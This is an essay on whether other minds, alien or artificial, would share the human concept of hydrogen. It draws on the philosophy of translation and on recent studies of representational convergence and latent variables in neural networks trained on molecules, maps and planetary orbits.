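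A sample, however, belongs to many kinds at once. The gas in Cavendish's flask was hydrogen, but it was also a flammable gas and a light one. Priestley used the name "inflammable air" for both hydrogen and carbon monoxide. It is harder still to say what "phlogiston" referred to, because chemists had no undisputed sample of it.

Requiring two people to make all the same inferences before they count as sharing a concept would be too strict. Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom had an electron in a circular orbit, and the quantum mechanics of the 1920s replaced the orbit with a cloud of probabilities. If every inference counted, Bohr would have replaced his concept of hydrogen with a different one in little more than a decade. If sharing is a matter of degree, Cavendish and Lavoisier shared much of the concept of the gas but very little of the concept of the element.

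Quine doubted that there is always a fact about what a foreign word means. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist who hears "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "connected rabbit parts" or "brief stage of a rabbit", and the linguist can make any of these fit by adjusting the rest of the translation. Similarly, an alien's word could mean "hydrogen atom" or "place where matter is in the hydrogen state". But both translations group the same samples and support the same predictions, so it doesn't matter here which is right.

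Donald Davidson argued in 1974 that the idea of a completely untranslatable set of concepts makes no sense. He held that we can treat sounds as language only if we can interpret many of them as expressing true beliefs about a world we share. If he is right, no alien science we could recognise would be as far beyond us as Rescher suggests.

Thomas Nagel objected that people who never developed beyond the mental age of nine could not understand Maxwell's equations, but the equations would still be true. We might be similarly unable to understand aliens' science. We could still see from their machines, before translating a word, that they predicted and controlled nature well. Davidson's argument also allows for partial failures of translation, so an alien could share our concepts of heat and weight but lack the concept of the atom.

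### Atoms as patterns in a field

An alien physics might describe the world as a continuous field, with no particles at the most basic level. Human physicists have worked with a theory like this. In 1867 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms were rings and knots of swirling motion in a perfect fluid that filled all of space. Hydrogen would have been one kind of whirl. These whirls could never come undone, which would explain why atoms last and why they come in distinct kinds. The theory failed, but it shows that a scientist can believe everything is made of a continuous fluid and still have the concept of an atom.

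If the aliens had a term for the stable pattern that we call a hydrogen atom, it would pass both tests, because it would refer to the same things as our term and support the same predictions about weights, spectral lines and reactions. The aliens might disagree with a nineteenth-century atomist that each atom remains a distinct individual when two atoms meet, and their view would be consistent with modern quantum physics.

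Alien scientists might record only how much hydrogen there was at each place, as a weather map records rainfall. They would then have the concept of the element but not of the atom. This would work well for most of chemistry, but treating hydrogen as continuous would not predict Brownian motion or the clicks of a radiation detector. They could correct this by adding that hydrogen comes in lumps of 1.67 × 10^(−24) grams, but then they would have a variable for the atom, whatever they called it.

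A science could easily avoid treating atoms as the basic ingredients of the world, but it would have much more difficulty matching our predictions about very small amounts of matter without any variable for atoms.

### How much one history can show

Weinberg supports the inevitabilist view by pointing out that scientists of every nation understand the laws of physics in the same way. He doesn't think Western influence or authority explains this, since authority counts for little within science. But scientists can agree without deferring to anyone, because they have the same kind of brain and learn from the same textbooks.

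This makes them much weaker evidence than the same number of independent groups would be. If the conclusions of n groups have a pairwise correlation of r, they carry about as much information as those of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent groups. With an illustrative correlation of 0.9, 1,000 groups would carry about as much information as 1.1 independent ones.

Simultaneous discoveries have the same weakness. Amedeo Avogadro in 1811 and André-Marie Ampère in 1814 suggested that equal volumes of gases contain equal numbers of particles, but both were responding to Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac's 1809 results. *Measure for Measure* argues that scientists with the same background knowledge and the same question will naturally reach the same answer, and that equally good theories may remain unexplored elsewhere.

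Earlier traditions were more independent, though not completely. Philosophers in ancient Greece and India proposed atoms, while most Chinese thinkers described matter as continuous. None of them had a concept of hydrogen. Later science combined ideas and data from many cultures. Whiteson and Warner note, for example, that Isaac Newton used sailors' observations of the tides from as far away as the Bay of Bengal.

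Human science is therefore close to a single case, and not a randomly chosen one. Only a mind that already has the concept of hydrogen can ask whether other minds would have it, so the human discovery of hydrogen gives very little evidence of how often others discover it. Whiteson, in *Aliens might not have the same physics as us*, also warns against extrapolating from human science alone.

Ostwald had the skill and the motive to do without atoms, and he gave up because his approach could not explain certain measurements. Aliens who treated matter as continuous would face the same difficulty if they made the same measurements, however different their bodies and history were from ours. But people did successful chemistry for more than a century before anyone made those measurements.

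## Whether separately trained networks represent matter alike

Human science gives us close to a single example of how minds come to understand matter, but neural networks can give us many more. Researchers can train one network on chemical formulas and another on the positions of atoms, then compare their internal representations. The comparison bears on the fourth premise, that minds pushed towards good models arrive at the same variable, not just the same predictions. The networks aren't fully independent, because people designed them all and chose their training data. But researchers can vary the design and the data, which nobody can do with the history of chemistry.

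### Comparing two networks

A network consists of layers of artificial neurons. When it processes an input, each neuron in a layer takes a numerical value, and the list of these values is that layer's *representation* of the input. We can compare two networks by checking whether both treat the same inputs as similar, which is called *representational alignment*. We compare similarities rather than the lists themselves because the fifth neuron in one network doesn't correspond to the fifth neuron in the other. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), the researcher Ilia Sucholutsky describes representational alignment as measuring "the similarity of similarities".

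One common measure counts shared neighbours. Suppose one simple network arranges substances by molecular weight and another arranges them by boiling point. For each of six substances, we list its two nearest neighbours in each network and count how many appear on both lists.

| Substance | Nearest by weight | Nearest by boiling point | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | methane, water | neon, methane | 1 |
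| Methane | water, neon | ethane, neon | 1 |
| Water | methane, neon | hydrogen peroxide, ethane | 0 |
| Neon | water, methane | helium, methane | 1 |
| Ethane | hydrogen peroxide, neon | methane, neon | 1 |
| Hydrogen peroxide | ethane, neon | water, ethane | 1 |

The networks share 5 neighbours out of a possible 12, for a score of 0.42, which is hardly better than chance. If the second network's two neighbours for each substance were drawn at random from the other five, the average score would be 2/5, or 0.40. In general, the average chance score is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours and n inputs. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01, so even a low score can be well above chance.

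Another popular measure, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), uses every pair of inputs, however far apart. For each network, it tabulates how similar the representations of the two inputs in each pair are. The CKA score is roughly the correlation between the two networks' tables, and a score of 1 means the tables match perfectly.

Alignment is only indirect evidence that two networks share a concept, because neither measure detects concepts. Two networks could agree on every neighbour even if neither had a separate variable for hydrogen. They could also disagree about neighbours when both had one, if some other property, such as size, had more effect on the distances in one of them.

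### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The present debate began in 2024, when *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues) argued that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects. The shadows correspond to data, such as pictures and sentences, which all come from the same world.

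Their main experiment, as Quanta Magazine describes it, used captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They gave the pictures to five vision networks and the captions to 11 language networks, and found that the more capable networks were more closely aligned. Two networks trained on the same pictures might be aligned only because both had learned the quirks of that collection, but a network trained only on text can't have learned those quirks.

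Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, lists three reasons researchers give for expecting convergence. Larger networks can represent more solutions, so two of them are more likely to have a good one in common. Training tends to favour simple solutions. Fewer representations work for many tasks at once than for only a few. Cifuentes also proved that nearly identical behaviour guarantees similar internal structure for some classes of world model but not for others.

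Alexei Efros, who has advised three of the paper's four authors, told Quanta that he thought they were wrong. He argued that the Wikipedia captions and pictures were chosen to contain much the same information, whereas most data don't translate so easily, which is why people visit art museums instead of just reading the catalogue. Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, holds that science looks for universals, so cases where networks agree are more informative than cases where they don't. Focusing on agreement may help find a theory, but it is a poor way to estimate how many minds would share a concept, since it sets aside the minds that don't.

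### Results that depend on the measure

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that size alone can raise alignment scores. When a representation contains many numbers relative to the number of inputs tested, CKA finds some agreement even between unrelated representations. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 30-layer networks have 900 pairs of layers, so there are 900 chances of a high score by luck. More capable networks usually have more layers and more neurons in each, so their scores could rise even if their representations were not converging.

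To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, and recalculated the scores many times. This shows what scores chance alone produces. If τ is the score that only 5 percent of the shuffled versions exceed, then

corrected score = (raw score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the raw score is below τ. For example, a raw score of 0.60 with a τ of 0.50 becomes 0.20.

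Gröger and colleagues then repeated the original experiment with 1,024 captioned pictures and 204 pairings of a vision network with a language network. CKA's correlation with the language network's capability was 0.86 before the correction and only 0.45 afterwards, but the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. The networks increasingly matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker convergence the "Aristotelian" hypothesis, and say that it refines the Platonic one without refuting it.

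For two minds to share a concept of hydrogen, it may be enough that they sort the same samples together, even if they disagree about how far apart the groups are.

Other researchers doubt that this settles what converges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ both in what they compare and in whether they use near or distant inputs. Shi, Han and colleagues argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that the original hypothesis is about one of the strongest possible kinds of agreement, while the evidence for it concerns one of the weakest.

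The choice of measure can determine in advance whether two networks match. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) gives two extremes. Some measures count two representations as the same whenever a reversible linear formula turns one into the other. If each input's representation contains at least as many numbers as there are inputs, such a formula nearly always exists, so almost any two networks will match. At the other extreme, a measure could require all the distances between the inputs' representations to be identical, and networks of different designs would almost never match. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but adds that researchers don't agree on what the representations are converging towards.

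### Fifty-nine networks that model matter

Pictures and captions contain little information about chemistry. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models that scientists use, or could use, to study molecules, materials and proteins. Some take a molecule as a string of letters or a graph of atoms and bonds, while others take the position of every atom in three dimensions. The protein models take either the sequence of a protein's building blocks or its folded shape, and three general language models take text. The models that use atomic positions range from about 700,000 to about 1.4 billion parameters.

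Edamadaka and colleagues sampled 50,000 structures from each of five datasets: small organic molecules (QM9), larger and more varied molecules (OMol25), two collections of inorganic materials (OMat24 and sAlex), and proteins (RCSB). They recorded each network's last layer before its output and used four measures:

- a version of neighbour overlap, with 25 neighbours, that also takes account of how similar the neighbours are
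- distance correlation, which uses the distances between all the structures
- intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent numbers are needed to describe a network's representations
- information imbalance, which tests how well closeness in one network predicts closeness in another.

Networks that read small molecules as strings were clearly aligned with networks that used atomic positions. These pairs were less aligned than pairs with the same kind of input, but more aligned than any pair of vision and language networks in the 2024 study. Protein networks that used sequences and those that used shapes were nearly twice as aligned as the best string-and-position pairs for small molecules. The agreement on small molecules is less surprising given that a string specifies which atoms are bonded and the QM9 molecules are all close to their most stable shapes, so the string already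 contains most of the information that the positions do.

The representations were also similarly complex. Their intrinsic dimension was about 5 for the small molecules, 8 for sAlex, and 10 for OMat24 and OMol25, and it varied little between most designs. The general language models, however, had much higher values on the small molecules.

Edamadaka and colleagues tested how well the networks predicted the energy of 1,000 materials from OMat24. The result most relevant to the fourth premise is that the smaller a network's error, the more its representation resembled that of the best network, UMA Medium. Shared training data could partly explain this, since UMA Medium and many of the other accurate networks had trained on OMat24. But the trend also held within a single family of networks as they grew larger and more accurate.

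The size effects Gröger and colleagues found are less of a concern for this result than for many others. It comes from comparing only one layer per network, so the researchers could not pick the best match, and they used a kind of neighbour measure that held up after correction. They found a similar trend on 1,000 small molecules, but there they used distance correlation, which depends on all the distances and may be easier to inflate. One network, MACE-OFF, was accurate on the small molecules even though its representation aligned poorly with those of the other accurate networks.

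For familiar materials, training data influenced how similarly networks represented matter more than design did. An eSEN network and an EqV2 network, which differ in design, were more alike when both were trained on OMat24 than two eSEN networks trained on different datasets. Design may matter more than data in language models. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that design predicted alignment better than the company or the origin of the data did when alignment was measured by CKA, but neighbour overlap gave no clear answer.

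On familiar materials, the weak networks had each gone wrong in their own way. The pattern reversed on OMol25, whose molecules were unlike anything in most of the networks' training data. Almost all the networks predicted energies badly, but their representations contained nearly identical information, and how closely they resembled each other now depended on their design rather than their training data. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the networks had collapsed onto a representation that left out important features of these molecules. Agreement between two networks can therefore mean that both have missed the same features, and it is evidence of a good shared concept only if their predictions are also good.

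### Atoms supplied in advance

The study has a more basic limit as evidence about hydrogen, because its inputs already identify the atoms. In one example that Edamadaka and colleagues print, a molecule is given as a list of positions and a list of atomic numbers, in which every hydrogen atom is a 1. A network given these lists doesn't have to discover, as chemists did, that matter consists of atoms or that some of them are of the same kind. The study shows that networks given the concept of an atom go on to organise molecules in similar ways.

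The strings are a partial exception, because chemists usually leave hydrogen out of them. Methane is just "C" and water is "O", and the reader is expected to fill in the rest. Another example in the study is

C[C@]12OC[C@H]1[C@H]1OC[C@H]12

which describes a molecule with ten hydrogen atoms but mentions only three. A network that predicted such molecules' properties well might need something like a latent variable for the missing seven. Edamadaka and colleagues didn't look for one, and the string still names the carbon and oxygen atoms and shows how they connect.

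The networks that predict energies also learned from calculated energies, not measured ones. People designed the approximate quantum mechanical methods used for these calculations, and the methods take the atomic nuclei as given. Part of what the networks have in common may therefore come from the approximations.

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested networks that had more to discover about their subject, geography. Park gave 5,075 real cities arbitrary labels, such as c_0865, and trained networks on seven kinds of question about them, including how far apart two cities are, what angle three of them form, and whether the line between one pair crosses the line between another. The networks were given only labels and answers, never a latitude or longitude, but in most cases a simple linear formula could recover a city's coordinates from its representation.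 The networks had in effect inferred the coordinates as latent variables.

Networks trained on one kind of question arranged the cities very differently depending on the kind. Questions about distance produced thin threads, questions about angles produced a curved sheet, and questions about compass directions produced separate fragments. Training on two or three kinds made the networks much more alike, even when they had no kind in common. Their average similarity, measured by CKA, reached about 0.85 in the later layers. Networks trained on most single kinds were also highly accurate, so accuracy doesn't explain the difference. Size doesn't explain it either, since Park compared networks of the same design at the same layers. A network trained on all seven kinds arranged its cities in a recognisable map of the world.

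This is good evidence for the third and fourth premises together, because training on more tasks led the networks to a common latent structure. But it comes from a single design and a small artificial world, and the map was not always as reusable as a concept should be. Park added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and trained the seven-task network further on questions about them. Training on angle questions improved the network at every kind of question about the new cities, but training on distance questions improved it only at distances. If the network had used one map for everything, learning a city's location from one kind of question would have been enough for all the others.

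Park's labels also specified which cities existed, so the networks had to learn only where the cities were. The closest equivalent in chemistry would be to label a set of flasks, give the networks the results of various tests, and see whether the networks learned which flasks contained the same gas.

### Learning how an environment changes

The cities in Park's study stayed fixed, but a world model also has to predict change. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared networks that predict change in five simulated environments. In two, the network steers through a space with obstacles, and in the others it pushes a block, a rope or a pile of grains. A fixed vision network first converts each image into numbers. A second network, the predictor, then learns to forecast the next image's numbers from those of earlier images and the actions taken.

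Li and colleagues used four kinds of vision network but kept the predictor's design the same. They used as a reference the predictor with the vision network DINOv2-S, which planned well in most of the environments. Over ten rounds of training, predictors that used SigLIP and MAE came to share more neighbours with the reference in most environments. Alignment usually fell when the images first entered the predictors and rose again as the predictors learned, so they were not simply passing on similarities that already existed between the vision networks.

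Li and colleagues also used a small adapter to join layers from one trained predictor to layers from another. Several of the combined networks could still plan with limited loss of performance. This is stronger evidence than shared neighbours because one network could use the other's representations, though the adapter may account for part of the result.

Predictors that used the fourth vision network, ResNet, had representations that stayed far from the reference's. ResNet has an older design that builds up an image from small local patches, whereas the other three are transformers, the design behind most current language models. The ResNet predictor also planned poorly in some environments, succeeding in only 26 percent of the block-pushing trials, compared with 90 percent for the reference. But poor performance can't fully explain the difference, because in one maze the ResNet predictor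 succeeded 76 percent of the time, slightly more often than predictors that used three larger versions of DINOv2, and was still the least aligned.

### Untrained networks that agree

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that untrained language models were more alike than trained ones, the opposite of what we would expect if learning about the world makes networks alike. They gave 14 models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and avoiding popular misconceptions. The trained models had an average CKA similarity of 0.612, while untrained versions with random settings scored 0.864. The untrained models also shared more neighbours, with an overlap of 0.592 compared with 0.435.

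A likely explanation for this is that both untrained models process the same text in roughly the same way. Two problems that contain many of the same words will produce similar values in almost any network of this design. Model size can't explain the result, since each untrained model was as large as its trained version. Chance would give an overlap of only about 0.006 with 5 neighbours and 800 problems.

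The shuffling test doesn't remove this kind of agreement, because it shows only that two networks' representations are related, not that learning made them so. This is a bigger problem for the 59 scientific models, many of which take the same lists of atoms, than for comparisons between a network that sees pictures and one that reads captions, whose inputs have much less in common. Edamadaka and colleagues included one random network for comparison, but the best check would be an untrained version of every design.

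Usama and Chang also found that the trained models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (a CKA of 0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). This resembles the collapse on unfamiliar molecules. They suggest that on hard problems the models spread their attention thinly over the whole text, so they differ less.

Mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. Usama and Chang tentatively suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways, while people and machines can reach a common-sense answer in many ways. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) similarly argues on theoretical grounds that the smallest networks able to solve a hard task must be closely aligned. If this is right, alignment should be strongest where a problem has few good solutions. Predicting the spectrum of hydrogen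 may well be such a problem, but none of these experiments tested it.

### The convergent abstraction hypothesis

Even if capable networks agree, they might agree because of what matter is like or because of what networks are like. A post from May 2026, *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, separates these possibilities with an analogy from evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct reptiles called ichthyosaurs have similar bodies but very different ancestors. They all needed to swim fast without wasting energy, and the same shape makes that possible in water. But that shape also depends on having a backbone, and squid, which hunt in the same water without one, look very different from sharks.

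The hypothesis is that learners arrive at the same abstractions when they have similar data, face similar pressures and have few good solutions available. Some pressures are nearly universal. Computation uses energy, so every physical mind benefits from compressing what it knows. An exact description of an apple would involve about 10^25 quantities, but its position and momentum are often enough. On this view, aliens would probably have concepts of arithmetic, geometry and physical objects, and also of liquids and containers if they live at roughly our scale.

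The author's list does not include atoms, which are too small for people to see or handle. By this reasoning, a mind's concept of hydrogen would depend on its instruments as well as on physics.

The natural abstraction hypothesis also predicts that minds will converge, but it adds that the world itself supplies the summaries they converge on. The post argues that agreement between similar learners can't establish this. The 59 scientific models, for example, agree about molecules, but they also share chemists' notation, methods of calculation and broadly similar training. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related philosophical point that networks can have similar internal structure without representing the same things. Agreement can also be fragile. The post notes that image classifiers that agree with people about ordinary photographs can go badly wrong when someone changes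 the pictures very slightly.

One commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* replied that the post hadn't explained how the two hypotheses differ. Almost every mind is under the pressures that matter, which are to predict well and to use little time and memory. If agreement required much more than these pressures, the claim that minds converge would lose most of its interest. Another commenter argued that wings evolved repeatedly because of the physics of flight, so the convergence is inseparable from the physical laws.

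That reply is persuasive if the universal pressures are enough by themselves. The experiments so far suggest they often aren't, at least for alignment. Park's networks needed several tasks to align, and the ResNet predictor remained different even though it had the same environment and task as the others. But networks can share concepts without aligning, so the ResNet predictor may have had the same variables in a different arrangement. To separate the hypotheses, researchers would have to make the learners as different as possible, keep the world the same, and look for particular variables.

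Another dispute returns to the problem that clusters depend on which properties one uses to describe things. One commenter pointed out that colours close together when described by their red, green and blue content can be far apart when described by hue, saturation and lightness. The commenter thought the natural abstraction hypothesis requires one right way of describing things. The convergent abstraction hypothesis doesn't, because minds might use similar descriptions for accidental reasons.

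A defender of natural abstractions answered that information theory does not need clusters. The commenter doubted that information theory had supplied an objective standard, since that would already have proved the natural abstraction hypothesis, and added that there are no concepts without clusters. The defender then drew points from two sources and smoothly warped the plot until no clusters were visible. The shortest description of the points still said that each came from one of two sources, and one could still guess fairly well which source a point came from. Both would remain true under almost any other way of plotting the points, provided it did not put different points in the same place.

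An alien might record the weight and spectrum of a gas on scales so strange that its records of different hydrogen samples didn't look alike to us. As long as the scales gave different measurements different values, the records would still contain the information that the samples were the same gas. But we couldn't infer from this whether the alien's model would have a separate variable for hydrogen.

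## Networks that predict well without the expected concept

A network could predict the behaviour of hydrogen very well without having a variable for hydrogen. The clearest experiments on this possibility use planetary orbits, because we already have two successful ways to predict them. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Newton later explained the ellipses by a gravitational force proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. Someone can use Kepler's ellipses to predict where a planet will be without using the concept of force, so a network that predicts orbits accurately could have learned either description.

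### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true positions. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that from predicting that every planet would stay where it was.

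Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had learned Newton's mechanics by examining how it generalised from new data. They invented 100 quantities, each a simple function of the masses, positions and velocities, and trained a separate copy of the network on 100 examples of each. Many generalisations fit so few examples, so the one a network learns reveals its inductive bias. A network organised around Newton's variables should have given similar answers for planets in similar states. This one often gave different answers for nearly identical states, and similar answers for states that were very different.

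They then trained the network to predict force. Given 1 percent of the true forces on the planets of our own solar system, it predicted the rest badly. In a larger test on simulated systems, a program searched for a short formula that matched the network's predicted forces. It returned a different formula for each of five samples, and none resembled Newton's law. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses. Three of the five left out distance.

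When Vafa and colleagues gave a very simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples, so the search procedure does not explain why it found other formulas for the network. But a search like this returns a formula even when the predictions are bad. The network's five formulas are therefore good evidence that its force predictions followed no consistent law, but weak evidence that it contained five strange laws of its own.

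Large language models also did poorly in a small version of this test in 2025, although their training text describes Newton's law many times. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without saying that those ten numbers were forces. The models mostly failed to fill in the rest of the forces, so a mind can have a concept without applying it to unlabelled data.

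Experiments with the board game Othello suggest what such networks learn instead. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always predicted a legal next move. When Vafa and colleagues trained them further to reconstruct the board, the networks often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. The networks had kept the distinctions that mattered for the next move and lost others.

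### Three changes to the learner

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure with orbits to the network's inductive biases. They made three changes, none of which referred to gravity.

The first was to use *smooth coordinates*. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a word, which the network initially represented with a random list of numbers. Two neighbouring bins therefore had no more in common at the start than two at opposite ends of the solar system. Even after training on 20 billion of these "words", the network represented positions only roughly. When Liu and colleagues tried to read off each bin's position with a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the network's internal values, they got an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network that can't recover distances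 accurately is unlikely to find a law that depends on distance.

Using fewer bins reduces the data needed for a good map. In small experiments with one-dimensional oscillations, ten times as many bins required about 14 times as much data for an equally good map. But fewer bins make predictions less precise, so Liu and colleagues gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead.

This caused a new problem. The network bases later predictions on its earlier ones, so small errors grew until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. The second change, *noisy contexts*, added random errors to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong positions. With the right amount of noise, the networks with smooth coordinates predicted orbits better than those with bins, whatever the amount of training data.

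They still hadn't learned Newton's mechanics. The third change was *short memory*. Liu and colleagues varied how many past positions the network could use, from 100 down to two, and used linear probes to look for variables describing the force on the planet and variables describing its elliptical orbit, including the ellipse's length, width and orientation.

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
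|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With a long memory, the network fitted ellipses, as Kepler did. With a short one, it computed forces, as Newton did.

### How both methods reach the same answer

Newton's method needs only two positions, because one can estimate the next from

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

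The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The last term contains the acceleration (the force divided by the planet's mass) and bends the path towards the sun. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1, in units where the acceleration is also 1, and the time step is 0.2, as in Liu and colleagues' simulations. The straight line alone would put the planet about 0.04 units too far out. Subtracting 0.2² × 1 = 0.04 in the direction of the sun reduces the error to about 0.0001.

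Kepler's method would use the earlier positions to work out that the orbit is a circle of radius 1 and that the planet advances about 11.5 degrees per step. It would then move the planet another 11.5 degrees around the circle. Kepler's method and the previous one give practically the same answer, but only the previous one involves a force.

Liu and colleagues found that the networks with longer memories predicted more accurately, which they attribute to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise. In the formula above, if each recorded position is off by about 0.01, the straight-line part of the prediction is off by about 0.022, more than half of what the force contributes. An ellipse fitted to 100 positions averages out most of these errors.

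A high probe score means that a variable is easy to read off, but doesn't by itself show that the network uses it. In these simulations the force depends only on the planet's position, so every network that receives the position has information about the force in some form. This is probably why even the lower scores in the table are around 0.9. Liu and colleagues also point out that a probe can find only what researchers thought to look for. A network that used neither ellipses nor forces might have gone unrecognised.

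### What would make force worth having

Liu and colleagues regard the ellipse-fitting network as a mere curve-fitter, and argue that scientific understanding requires knowing the mechanism that produces the data. They speculate that only a network that has learned the mechanism could handle situations far outside its training. They may be right about new situations, but they somewhat undervalue the ellipse model. Every orbit in the data was an ellipse that a few numbers described completely, so the same data supported two good models, one of which did not include force.

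The theory of natural latents would even lead us to expect the ellipse. The shape and orientation of a planet's ellipse and the timing of its motion account for all of its positions, and we can work them out from any reasonable stretch of the orbit. The force changes from moment to moment, so no single value holds for the whole orbit. All the orbits share the law of gravity, but Liu and colleagues kept the sun's mass constant, so nothing about the law varied between orbits for a network to track.

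The concept of force becomes useful for tasks for which an ellipse isn't enough, such as predicting how two planets disturb each other, where a spacecraft will go after firing its engine, or how fast an apple falls. Vafa and colleagues' simulations contained nothing of this kind. They left out the pull of the planets on one another and calculated each path by solving Kepler's equation. The network was extremely good at one task that didn't require the concept of force, so its failure to form that concept doesn't count against the third premise, which is about competence across many tasks. The failure does refute the simpler idea that accurate prediction is enough to produce the concept.

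In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) trained many networks on problems in mechanics. As the training data included more physical systems, the networks' theories tended to converge, though sometimes the networks split into groups with different theories. On textbook problems, they settled on one of two standard descriptions. The Hamiltonian description starts from a system's total energy, and the Lagrangian usually starts from the difference between the system's energy of motion and its stored energy. Only the Lagrangian description continued to work on problems beyond the textbook. This supports the third premise, but the design of the networks drew on both descriptions, so it is weaker evidence about learners that start with neither.

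Similarly, a network trained only to predict the wavelengths of hydrogen's spectral lines might well learn Balmer's formula without learning the concept of the atom. It would need that concept only if it also had to predict something else, such as how much hydrogen combines with a gram of oxygen.

### Earlier networks that found familiar variables, or missed them

For several years before the orbit experiments, researchers had been asking whether networks would rediscover the variables of physics. *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2018) introduced SciNet, a network that must compress its observations into a few numbers and answer questions from those numbers alone. Given the positions of a pendulum that gradually slows down, SciNet stored the frequency and the rate of slowing as separate numbers and left the spare numbers unused.

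In its best-known test, SciNet received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth, once a week for the length of Copernicus's life, and had to predict later ones. Mars sometimes appears to stop and move backwards in Earth's sky, but both planets move steadily forwards around the Sun, Earth by about 6.9 degrees a week and Mars by about 3.7. SciNet stored combinations of the two planets' angles around the Sun, although its data contained only views from Earth.

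SciNet's set-up made Sun-centred angles almost the only option. Iten and colleagues allowed the stored numbers to change only by adding the same amount each week, and they simulated the orbits as perfect circles. Real orbits are slightly elliptical, so the angles would not advance by exactly equal steps. SciNet also stored mixtures of the two angles rather than each angle separately, so its stored numbers contained the information Copernicus had, but no single variable gave the position of either planet. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) repeated the set-up and again got mixtures.

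Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) assumed less in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*. They trained networks to predict the next frames of a video, then estimated the smallest number of variables that could describe what was moving. Each frame consisted of 49,152 numbers. A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another, needs only four variables: the angle of each arm and how fast each angle is changing. The estimate was 4.71. Ordinary rounding would give 5, but Chen and colleagues rounded to the nearest even number, 4, because they knew from physics that positions and speeds come in pairs.

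The researchers then forced a second network to describe the pendulum with exactly four numbers. According to Columbia Engineering (2022), two of these loosely matched the angles of the arms, but the researchers could not match the other two to anything they could think of, including speeds and energies. Each time they restarted the program, it found the same number of variables, but the variables were different. Hod Lipson, who led the laboratory, had wondered whether intelligent aliens would discover our laws of physics or describe the universe differently. Columbia Engineering presents the result as a sign that other descriptions are possible.

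If two numbers x and y describe a system completely, then so do x + y and x − y, and countless more complicated combinations. The training did not favour the combination that people use. A further network, trained on labelled examples, could recover the angles of the arms to within about ten degrees, so information about the familiar variables was partly present. The separate runs found the same number of variables, but not the same variables, which is not enough to pass the working test for sharing a concept.

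In later work on the same kinds of video, the variables depended heavily on what else researchers required of them. In *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024), the variables traced smooth paths when the training required smoothness and were highly disorganised when it didn't. The networks in *Physics-informed Discovery of State Variables in Second-Order and Hamiltonian Systems* (2024) had some general physics built in. They had room for ten variables but used four for the double pendulum, a count that needed no rounding.

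### A case where memorising works just as well

A concept can make a large difference to performance on new cases but none on familiar ones. *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables* (Ried, Eva and colleagues, 2019) showed this with a very simple agent. The agent knew 27 objects only by number and predicted the results of six experiments on them, such as hanging an object from a spring or moving it past a compass. Each object had a mass, an electric charge and a size, with three possible values each. The agent couldn't observe these properties, but each determined the results of two experiments.

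One version of the agent connected objects directly to results, which amounts to memorising a table. After 10,000 rounds, it predicted about 90 percent of results correctly. The other version had a layer of unlabelled units between the objects and the results, and needed five million rounds to do as well. The units in that layer formed groups that corresponded to the hidden properties. Over 20 runs, the analysis found an average of 3.00 hidden variables, which is the correct number.

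Ried and colleagues then left one combination of object and experiment out of training. The memorising agent could only guess, and was right a third of the time. The agent with the extra layer was right 69 percent of the time on average, though this varied a lot between runs. It could, for example, have learned from the spring that an object was heavy and used this to predict how the object would move when struck.

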